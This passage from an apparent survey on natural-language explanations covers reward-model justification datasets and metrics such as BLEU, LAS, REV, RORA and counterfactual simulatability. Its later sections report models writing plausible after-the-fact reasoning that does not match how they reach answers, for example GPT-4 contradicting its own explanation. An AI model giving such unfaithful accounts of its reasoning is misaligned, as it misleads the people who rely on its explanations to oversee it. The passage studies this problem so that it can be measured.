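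In one hard sentence, Justin spends less on dog food than Eric because one of them has a puppy. The worker explained that a puppy eats less than a dog. GPT-3 wrote that someone who has a Y at home "will spend less on Y", which has the required form but leaves out the reason. Examples of other hard sentences did not help GPT-3 significantly more than examples of easy ones.

These results show that an average over a whole dataset can hide a difference between human and model explanations of hard items, because most items may be easy for both people and GPT-3. They do not show that people still explain hard items better, since current models are far more capable than GPT-3. A new comparison would need to report hard items separately and choose them with a current model, because sentences that confused a classifier in 2022 may no longer be hard.

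In both studies, GPT-3 justified an answer it had been given, as the workers did, so its text does not describe how a model reaches its own predictions. Sun proposes two techniques for describing that process, both of which turn highlights of what influenced the model into free text.

### Justifying a preference between two responses

Many people who write explanations for AI developers today are judging the output of language models. Developers use these judgments to train reward models, which score responses so that a language model can learn to produce the ones people prefer. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) showed annotators a prompt and two responses and asked which was better and by how much. Annotators could not choose a tie, but they could reject both responses. As in LiveNLI, each annotator also wrote a justification for their own choice.

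In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected a larger dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons and set the length of justifications at one or two sentences, or 10 to 50 English words. ACT-X had the same minimum but no maximum. The justifications average 215 characters, compared with 483 in HelpSteer2-Preference, which had no such limit. The limit probably explains much of the difference, but the researchers also changed the prompts and recruited many new annotators.

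A ban on naming the label would serve no purpose in these datasets. To train a model on the HelpSteer2-Preference justifications, the researchers arranged each one so that the reasons come first and a statement of which response is better comes last. The model therefore explains before it predicts, and its text has to state the label because a program reads the model's choice from that last statement.

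The human justifications did not improve this model overall. The researchers trained several versions of Llama 3.1, an open language model, and scored them on RewardBench, a test in which the model has to pick the better of two responses:

| Training target | Overall score | Hard conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full justification, then the choice | 88.1 | 82.2 |
| Statement of the choice only | 88.4 | 78.7 |
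| Just "Response 1" or "Response 2" | 90.0 | 80.0 |

The version trained on full justifications did best on hard conversations, the category closest to the training data, where both responses are good and one is slightly better. Most of its deficit came from mathematics and code, where it scored 84.9, compared with 90.9 for the version trained on the choice alone. The researchers suggest that the model learns why a response is better more effectively on its own than from people's explanations. Their dataset had fewer than 7,000 comparisons, and they add that more examples or more structured justifications might give a different result.

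Explaining first worked better with the newer dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference. Wang and colleagues used it to train models to write a critique of the responses before scoring them. The best of these scored 84.2% on one benchmark and 75.1% on another, while the best models that gave only a score reached 82.4% and 73.7%. But the critique-writing models learned by reinforcement, which rewards a model for agreeing with people's preferences and lets it find its own wording, so the gain is not evidence that imitating human justifications helps. The two kinds of model also started from different language models, and writing a critique takes more than 100 times as much computation as giving a score.

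Both kinds of model still depended on human judgment, because they were trained on people's choices. More than 6,400 annotators took part. Those who judged science questions needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed experience as software engineers. They could search the internet but could not use language models. A written reason lets others check a judgment, and sometimes contains information that the rating lacks.

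In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 12,600 ratings of how completely a model or a person had answered a question about a news article. Workers rated each answer as complete, missing minor information, missing major information or missing everything, and explained their choice. They often disagreed. In one case, some workers called the missing information minor and others major, but several of them wrote that the answer left out the same fact, that the Sherpas in the article might not return.

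Wadhwa and colleagues gave GPT-4 each worker's rating and explanation, the article and a scoring guide, and asked it for a score from 0 to 100. Under the guide, an answer that lacks minor details loses between 5 and 30 points, depending partly on the explanation. The resulting scores were closer to those of three experts who had used the same guide, and workers agreed with one another about as much as before. The researchers could write the guide after the workers had finished because the explanations recorded details that the four rating options left out.

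## Scoring explanation models

An explanation model can score well because its text resembles what workers wrote, because people find it convincing, or because it helps someone predict the model's answer. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the others. On e-SNLI, one model's text resembled the reference explanations about as closely as a human writer's did, but earned only about a third of the available marks for correctness.

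### Overlap with reference explanations

BLEU counts how many of the word sequences in a model's text also occur in a reference explanation. For each length n from one word to four, p_n is the share of the model's sequences that match. The score combines the four shares:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 if the model's text is at least as long as the reference and exp(1 − r/c) if it is shorter, where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the model's text.

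One worker's explanation for the e-SNLI pair about two doctors performing surgery is "Not every patient is a man". If a model writes "Not every patient is a doctor", which is true but irrelevant, it shares five of six words with this reference, four of five pairs, three of four triples and two of three four-word sequences. Its BLEU is therefore (1/3)^(1/4), or about 0.76. If another model writes "The patient could be a woman", a good explanation, it shares only "patient" and "a" with the reference and no pair of words, so its BLEU is 0. Researchers usually pool the counts over a whole test set, which reduces these extremes, but text in the workers' most common pattern still has the advantage.

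The rules given to workers affect models' scores. ACT-X references average about 14 words, perhaps partly because of the ten-word minimum. If a model wrote seven-word explanations, BLEU's brevity penalty would multiply its score by exp(1 − 14/7), or about 0.37, even if every word sequence in them matched the references.

CIDEr also compares sequences of one to four words, but gives more weight to those that are rare in the dataset. It turns each text into a list of weighted counts and measures how similar the two lists are. "He is" counts for almost nothing and "lawn mower" for a lot. This suits explanations, because they often cite objects as evidence. But to score well, the model has to use the same names as the workers. If a ban had made workers write "a wheeled machine", a model that wrote "lawn mower" would lose points.

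Results from Park and colleagues suggest that overlap measures depend heavily on style. On ACT-X, they compared a model trained on image captions with a simpler one, without attention, trained on workers' explanations. The simpler model scored much higher on BLEU (16.9 against 6.9) and CIDEr (33.3 against 20.3). Human judges saw little difference, rating 21.4% of the simpler model's explanations at least as good as the worker's, compared with 22.9% for the model trained on captions.

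Camburu and colleagues checked BLEU on e-SNLI by scoring human text in the same way as the models' text. Each test pair has three explanations, so they compared the third with the first two and got a BLEU of 22.51. They then scored their models against the same two references:

| Explanations | BLEU | Correct explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predict-then-explain | 22.40 | 34.68% |
| Explain-then-predict, no attention | 24.14 | 49.8% |
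| Explain-then-predict, with attention | 27.58 | 64.27% |

BLEU ranked the three models in the same order as manual grading did, so it may be of some use for comparing similar models trained on the same text. But it is a poor measure of how good they are. The best model scored five BLEU points higher than the crowdworkers, yet it lost over a third of the marks in manual grading, whereas the crowdworkers had lost about a tenth in the earlier audit. Camburu and colleagues concluded that BLEU was unreliable for this task and relied on their own grading.

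### Why matching human text does not show faithfulness

A reference explanation supports the dataset's label, which may differ from the label the model chose. Hase and colleagues imagine a case where a model predicts B but the dataset's label is A. The model would then get a higher BLEU score by arguing against its own answer.

When the ACT-X model misclassified house painting as vacuuming, its explanation mentioned a vacuum cleaner, which fitted its prediction, but an explanation about paint would probably have scored higher. The same effect may explain part of the drop in the model's CIDEr score when it had to explain its own predictions instead of the correct answers. The higher score, for explaining correct answers, does not measure how well the model explains its own predictions.

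Overlap is no better as evidence of faithfulness when the prediction is right. Suppose that two models label a photograph "mowing lawn". One responds to the mower and the other to the large area of grass, because most such photographs in its training data had that label. If both learn from the workers' text to write "he is pushing a lawn mower", they get the same score. The sentence is misleading about how the second model chose its label, but the score doesn't reflect this because the workers who wrote the references knew nothing about either model.

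### Asking people to judge or to guess

Human judges can recognise a good explanation that shares no words with the reference. Park and colleagues took 1,000 items from each test set and showed three people the model's explanation beside a worker's, without telling them which was which. The model succeeded on an item if at least two of the three judged its explanation as good as the worker's or better. It succeeded on 45.1% of the VQA-X items and a somewhat smaller share of the ACT-X items.

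The researchers used only items that the model had answered correctly, so these figures exclude wrong answers, for which a persuasive explanation would do the most harm. The judges also had no information about how the model worked, so they could assess only plausibility. Ratings can also be skewed by explanations that give the answer away, which workers tended to prefer in a study by Hase and colleagues.

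Park and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people notice a model's mistakes. Participants guessed whether the model had answered correctly, which it had in half the cases. They saw the image, the question if there was one, the correct answer and the explanation, but not the model's prediction. The full model's explanation included a map of the image regions it had weighted most heavily.

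| What people saw in addition | VQA-X | ACT-X |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 57.5% | 51.5% |
| Text and regions, from a model trained on captions | 66.5% | 72.5% |
| Text only, from a model trained on explanations | 61.5% | 76.5% |
| Text and regions, from a model trained on explanations | 70.0% | 80.5% |

The explanations clearly helped, but part of the benefit could come from leakage of the predicted label. If the correct answer is "Cello, Sitting" and the explanation says that the woman is strumming a guitar, anyone can tell that the model was wrong without learning why. Stating only the predicted label would work even better, bringing a careful person close to 100% accuracy.

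Leakage would also help explain why the gain was larger on ACT-X (29 points) than on VQA-X (12.5). An ACT-X explanation usually mentions objects that suggest one activity, while many VQA-X answers are "yes" or "no", which are harder to infer from the text. The datasets also differ in task and writing rules, so this is only a plausible reading. The highlighted regions seem to have mattered a good deal on VQA-X, since the caption-trained model did better with them than the explanation-trained model did without them.

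### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Hase and colleagues designed a score that tries to separate an explanation's content from leakage. They start from simulatability, which is how well an observer, the simulator, can predict a model's output. The simulator's accuracy when it has both the input and the explanation doesn't show whether the explanation's content helped, because the input alone might have been enough or the explanation might have simply stated the output.

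To deal with the first problem, they subtract what the simulator could do without the explanation. Let x be the input, e the explanation and ŷ the model's output, and let 1[ŷ | …] be 1 if the simulator predicts ŷ correctly from what follows the bar and 0 otherwise. For each item, the effect of the explanation is:

d = 1[ŷ | x, e] − 1[ŷ | x]

An explanation's effect is 1 if it turns the simulator's wrong guess into a right one, −1 if it turns a right guess into a wrong one, and 0 if it changes nothing. The explanation that people who run too hard are likely to be "exhausted" scored 1. A worker's explanation "being able to use", for a question whose answer was "economic boom", scored −1 because it led the simulator to a wrong option.

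To deal with leakage, they run an explanation-only test on every item. If the simulator can predict ŷ from e alone, the item goes into the leaking group, and otherwise into the non-leaking group. Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) is the average effect in each group, averaged over the two groups:

- LAS₁ = the mean of d over the n₁ leaking items
- LAS₀ = the mean of d over the n₀ non-leaking items
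- LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2

The groups have equal weight however many items they contain, so a model cannot get a high score just by leaking on most items. Suppose that 90 explanations out of 100 leak:

| Group | Items | Right without explanation | Right with explanation | Mean effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaking | 90 | 72 | 88 | 16/90 ≈ 0.178 |
| Non-leaking | 10 | 5 | 4 | −1/10 = −0.1 |

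Without adjusting for leakage, the gain is (92 − 77)/100 = 0.15. LAS is (0.178 − 0.1)/2, or about 0.04, because the explanations that did not leak made the simulator slightly less accurate.

The example also shows that LAS can be unstable. If the explanation had helped the simulator with one more non-leaking item, LAS₀ would have been 0 and LAS about 0.09, a rise of 0.05. One more success in the leaking group would have raised LAS by less than 0.006. If every explanation leaks, n₀ is zero and LAS is undefined.

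An explanation that restates the label can still earn credit under LAS. If all 90 leaking explanations only named the output, the simulator would get all 90 right, and LAS₁ would rise to 0.2. The adjustment limits the leaking group to half of the score, but it does not distinguish reasons from restatements within that group.

#### Results on CoS-E and e-SNLI

Hase and colleagues trained their T5 simulator to predict the outputs of the model under test, and hid either the input or the explanation at random so that it learned to use each by itself. They compared workers' explanations with those of four systems, all built on T5. The first two used the explain-then-predict and predict-then-explain designs. The third generated an explanation for every possible answer, then used these explanations to choose one. The fourth was trained both to predict and to explain, but generated its explanation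 without using its prediction as input.

| Explanations | CoS-E: LAS | CoS-E: BLEU | e-SNLI: LAS | e-SNLI: BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workers' | 14.73 | – | 4.31 | – |
| One per possible answer | 10.32 | 7.14 | 6.74 | 20.94 |
| Explain-then-predict | 3.76 | 7.12 | 0.55 | 19.96 |
| Predict-then-explain | −1.31 | 5.43 | 4.34 | 19.41 |
| Written without seeing the prediction | −7.07 | 6.33 | −15.83 | 19.54 |

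LAS is given in percentage points. The system that wrote one explanation per answer scored close to the workers on both datasets. It scored higher than they did on e-SNLI, but its 95% confidence interval there is ±4.53 points, so the lead is weak evidence of a real difference. Systems that wrote each explanation for a particular answer scored higher than their counterparts that did not.

Hase and colleagues found no correlation between BLEU and LAS. On CoS-E, the two best systems had almost the same BLEU scores, 7.14 and 7.12, although one system's explanations helped the simulator much more.

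The researchers also did the simulator's job themselves on 600 items. Their results correlated with T5's at 0.53 on which explanations leaked, but at only 0.29 on each explanation's effect. Of the 159 explanations that turned T5's wrong guess into a right one, only 50 did the same for the researchers. Most of the others made no difference to them, often because they could already predict the output from the input. LAS therefore depends on who or what acts as the simulator, and a score based on T5 may overstate how much an explanation helps a person.

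#### Training a model to leak less

Hase and colleagues also tried to improve the explanations during training. They added a term that rewards the model when the simulator predicts its output from the input and explanation together, and penalises it when the simulator succeeds with the explanation alone:

L = −mean of [α log p(ŷ | x, e) − (1 − α) log p(ŷ | e)]

Here p is the probability that the simulator assigns to the model's output, and α balances the reward against the penalty. The penalty resembles ACT-X's ban on naming the label, but it covers anything that lets the simulator guess the output, including paraphrases and typical phrases.

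The method reduced leakage. For the predict-then-explain model on CoS-E, the share of leaking explanations fell from 85.58% to 75.21%, and LAS rose from −1.31 to 3.08, though the rise in LAS could be due to chance. Only one of four such comparisons showed a statistically significant change in LAS, from −15.83 to −10.08 for the weakest system on e-SNLI. That system's explanations still did more harm than good. BLEU fell in all four comparisons, as expected when a model stops imitating text that mostly leaks. A second training method, based on reinforcement learning, was unstable.

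### REV

LAS records only whether the simulator was right, so it cannot tell a reason from a restatement if both lead to the correct answer. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, propose measuring how much an explanation adds to a sentence that merely restates the question and answer. The method has three steps:

1. A program turns each question and its answer into a statement b. For example, the question of where to keep mushrooms fresh, with the answer "refrigerator", becomes "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator."
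2. The researchers train two T5 models to predict the label y. One of them, g′, sees only b. The other, g, sees b and the explanation r.
3. The score is the difference between the log-probabilities that the two models give to the label.

REV = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b)

Suppose g′ gives the label a probability of 0.5. If the explanation raises this to 0.9, the score is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If the explanation only repeats the statement, the probability should stay at 0.5, giving a score of 0. If it points to another answer and the probability falls to 0.2, the score is about −0.92.

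REV compares each explanation with b, which already contains the label, so restating the label should add nothing. When the researchers entered such restatements as explanations on ECQA, REV gave them low scores, as intended. LAS scored them highly, as did the plain accuracy gain, in which the simulator predicts the dataset's label with no adjustment for leakage.

| Dataset | Workers' explanations | T5's explanations of the correct answer |
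| --- | --- | --- |
| QuaRTz | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| ECQA | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| CoS-E | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| e-SNLI | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The scores rank ECQA and CoS-E in the same order as people who have read them. On CoS-E, a model trained on the workers' explanations produced explanations that scored higher than the workers' own, possibly because it avoided their worst writing. Overlap measures could not have shown this, because they score a model's text by its similarity to the workers' text.

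Chen, Brahman and colleagues attribute the very low e-SNLI score to template-like explanations. The statement b is probably another cause. For natural language inference, b paraphrases a sentence such as "[premise] implies [hypothesis]", which practically states the label. If g′ already gives the label a probability of 0.93, even a perfect explanation can add only about 0.07. The e-SNLI score may therefore be near its maximum, so we can't conclude from it that the explanations are worse than those in CoS-E.

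People who rated 230 ECQA items ranked the workers' explanations first, followed by T5's explanations when it was given the correct answer, when it answered before explaining, and when it explained before answering. REV gave the same order, while LAS and the plain gain reversed the last two. REV doesn't measure whether an explanation is true, and it can give a high score to a well-argued wrong answer. It also depends on the quality of the explanations used to train g, so a dataset collected with poor instructions would make REV a poor measure.

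### RORA

Jiang, Lu and colleagues object that REV fails when the restatement reveals the label completely. Their measure, RORA, is meant to remove the parts of an explanation that leak the label before measuring how much the rest helps. It compares a model that sees the question and the explanation with a model that sees only the question.

First, the researchers use their small explanation-only model to find the words that reveal the label and mark those whose average contribution is above a threshold.

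Next, a T5 model rewrites the marked words once for each possible label. For an explanation that ends with "The answer is True", it would produce one version with "True" and another with "False". The model will probably keep a marked word that does not depend on the label, such as "horses" in an explanation about riding, so marking a few extra words does limited harm.

The researchers then train the final model on all the versions, always with the correct label for the question. "True" and "False" now appear equally often beside each label, so they no longer help. An extra penalty during training pushes the model towards a rule that works equally well on every version, which means ignoring whatever differs between them. The score is the average of:

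log p(y | x, r) − log q(y | x)

Here p comes from this model and q from the one that sees only the question.

To test the measures, the researchers used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, that require several facts to answer. They scored the human explanations, the same explanations with the answer added, and two kinds of text that explain nothing. By their standard, a good measure should give the first two similar scores and score both above the other two.

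| Text | RORA | REV | LAS | Plain gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human explanation | 0.115 | −0.038 | 0.024 | 0.138 |
| Human explanation with the answer added | 0.119 | 0.145 | undefined | 0.406 |
| Question and answer restated | 0.043 | −0.005 | 0.131 | 0.376 |
| Answer only | 0.038 | 0.147 | undefined | 0.406 |

Only RORA passed. LAS was undefined for two rows because every explanation in them leaked the answer. REV was highest for the bare answer, probably because the restatement leaves little doubt about a yes-or-no answer, and an explicit "True" removes the rest.

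REV did better on the multiple-choice questions of ECQA, where the human explanations scored 0.284 and the bare answer scored −0.010. Under RORA, they scored 1.30 and 0.025. LAS and the plain gain again did not separate reasons from restatements, and LAS scored the bare answer (0.506) above the human explanation (0.365). The REV and RORA papers thus disagree partly about which task to test on.

CoS-E explanations scored 0.398 on RORA, only slightly higher than the 0.325 for a restatement of the question and answer. This fits the earlier finding that people rejected both kinds of text for 92 of 100 CoS-E questions.

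Jiang, Lu and colleagues also had people rate explanations by four language models for 229 StrategyQA questions. RORA and the raters both ranked GPT-4 first, followed by GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Flan-T5. For individual explanations, RORA's scores correlated with the ratings at 0.36 and REV's at 0.05. RORA's correlation is high enough to compare models over many items but too low to pick out individual bad explanations.

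RORA might not suit ACT-X. A small classifier can guess an activity from words such as "pool" or "mower", so RORA could mark the evidence as a leak. Nobody seems to have tried it on this dataset. Its scores also depend on settings, and fall towards zero when the training penalty is too strong. Like REV, RORA does not check whether an explanation is true.

### Testing the measures themselves

Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, propose three checks for any score based on how well an explanation helps a simulator predict a model's output:

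- The highest score should go to the predicted label itself, used as the explanation.
- The score should change when someone alters the meaning of that text, and stay the same when someone only rewords it.
- The score for the predicted label should not depend on how accurate the model is.

They compared several kinds of simulator without adjusting for leakage, so their results do not directly test LAS. The table gives three of them on e-SNLI, with the model's predicted label as the explanation:

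| Simulator | Gain from the label | Change when its meaning changes | Gap between right and wrong predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained, then trained on the dataset's labels | −1.70 | 40.53 | 20.18 |
| Pretrained, then trained on the model's predictions | 9.10 | 5.23 | 32.97 |
| Trained on the predictions without pretraining | 54.77 | 40.83 | 1.85 |

The first two columns of figures should be high and the last low. The second simulator is closest to the one Hase and colleagues used. Even the predicted label raised its accuracy by only 9.1 points, probably because a pretrained model can already guess most e-SNLI labels from the sentences. None of the existing measures passed all three checks. The simulator without pretraining did best on the first and third, but on CoS-E it was much less sensitive to changes in meaning than the one trained on the dataset's labels.

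Chan and colleagues repeated the first check with five people and 50 CoS-E questions. To imitate a simulator without pretraining, they replaced every letter with the next one in the alphabet, so that "hello" became "ifmmp". Seeing the predicted label improved people's guesses by 71.6 points with the coded questions, which they could not read, and by 51.6 points with the ordinary ones.

FRAME's first check conflicts with RORA's aim of giving a bare label almost no credit. Both can be reasonable, because FRAME tests whether a score measures agreement between an explanation and a prediction, while RORA is meant to measure new information. But no measure can satisfy both, so a researcher has to choose. Chan and colleagues concede that a label reveals very little about anyone's reasoning, and conclude that agreement between explanation and label is not enough to show either faithfulness or plausibility.

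### Language models as raters

Researchers can also ask a language model to rate explanations. *ACORN* tested this with 3,500 explanations of answers to commonsense questions. Five people rated each one for overall quality and seven specific properties, such as whether it was factual and how much new information it gave. Four language models then rated explanations using the same guidelines as the human raters.

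GPT-4o did best, with an average correlation of 0.72 with the majority ratings. It was most reliable on whether an explanation contrasted the answers and least reliable on whether it contained unnecessary information. The highest correlation reached by any model ranged from 0.54 to 0.93, depending on the property. When a model replaced a randomly chosen rater out of the five, agreement usually stayed the same or rose slightly, so the stronger models behaved much like an ordinary rater.

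A language model was less useful than a third person as an extra rater. Ratings from two people and a model had a correlation of 0.83 with the original majority, compared with 0.89 for three people. With three or more people, adding a model made almost no difference or slightly worsened the result. The researchers recommend using models for development and filtering, and people for the final evaluation. They tested models from 2024, so current ones may rate explanations more accurately.

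The human ratings also show how fluency relates to quality:

| Source of explanations | Overall (1 to 5) | Well written | New information (0 to 3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoS-E | 1.89 | 34% | 0.32 |
| CoS-E, made more fluent by GPT-3.5 | 2.06 | 72% | 0.42 |
| ECQA | 3.05 | 57% | 1.29 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.20 | 97% | 1.00 |

Rewriting the CoS-E explanations doubled the share that people considered well written but hardly improved the overall rating. In a statistical model of the overall ratings, new information had 58% of the total predictor weight and good writing had 7%. In the earlier study of GPT-3's explanations, by contrast, acceptability was related to grammar but hardly to new information. The results may differ because *ACORN* covers a wider range of quality. It includes many explanations with no content, while the earlier study may have rated fewer of these.

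### Predicting a model's other answers

LAS, REV and RORA all test an explanation on the input it explains. A model that invents a good argument after choosing its answer can do well on all three. Chen, Brahman and colleagues saw something like this when they applied REV to two language models that wrote out their reasoning before answering commonsense questions. GPT-3 answered 77% correctly and LaMDA 59%, but GPT-3's average REV score was 0.92 and LaMDA's was 0.99. The written reasoning supported the models' answers about equally well whether the answers were right or wrong.

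*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model's explanation predicts the model's answers to other inputs, which the paper calls counterfactual simulatability. If a model's explanation for why eagles can fly is that all birds can fly, the model should also answer that penguins can fly. That answer would be wrong, but it would show that the explanation described a rule the model follows.

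In one example, GPT-4 said it is hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca. It explained that people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, do not commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite. The explanation was sensible and supported the first answer, so testing that question alone would not have revealed the inconsistency.

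The researchers had language models write up to ten related questions for each explanation. People then decided which answer, if any, the explanation implied for each question, and the researchers discarded questions with no implied answer. Precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gave the implied answer. The researchers also measured generality, or how varied these questions are, because an explanation that applies to many situations tells a reader more.

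They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on StrategyQA and on a task in which the model picks the response people preferred. For the second task, GPT-4 replaced the human readers because it agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another.

| Model and order | StrategyQA | Choosing the preferred response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, explanation first | 77.3% | 86.3% |
| GPT-3.5, answer first | 76.8% | 85.2% |
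| GPT-4, explanation first | 81.1% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4, answer first | 83.9% | 91.5% |

Both tasks have two possible answers, so random answers would match about half the time. Explaining before answering made no clear difference, although one might expect text that comes before an answer to reveal more about how the model reached it. As a check, the researchers made models justify the answer they had not chosen. Precision on StrategyQA fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure can detect explanations that do not fit a model's behaviour.

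Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found an explanation (0.012). Different people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.388, so noise in the ratings cannot fully explain the low figure. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make the explanations any more accurate about the model. The low correlation is the most direct evidence against treating similarity to workers' text, or approval by human judges, as a sign of faithfulness.

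High precision doesn't prove faithfulness either. A true explanation often implies true answers, and a capable model may give those answers for other reasons. The most informative questions are those where the explanation implies a different answer from the one the model would otherwise probably give, as with the penguins. If an ACT-X model's explanation mentions a lawn mower, researchers could edit the mower out of the photograph and see whether the prediction changes.

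The precision figures do not describe current models, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old. But measuring faithfulness is still an open problem, according to Sun's 2026 thesis.
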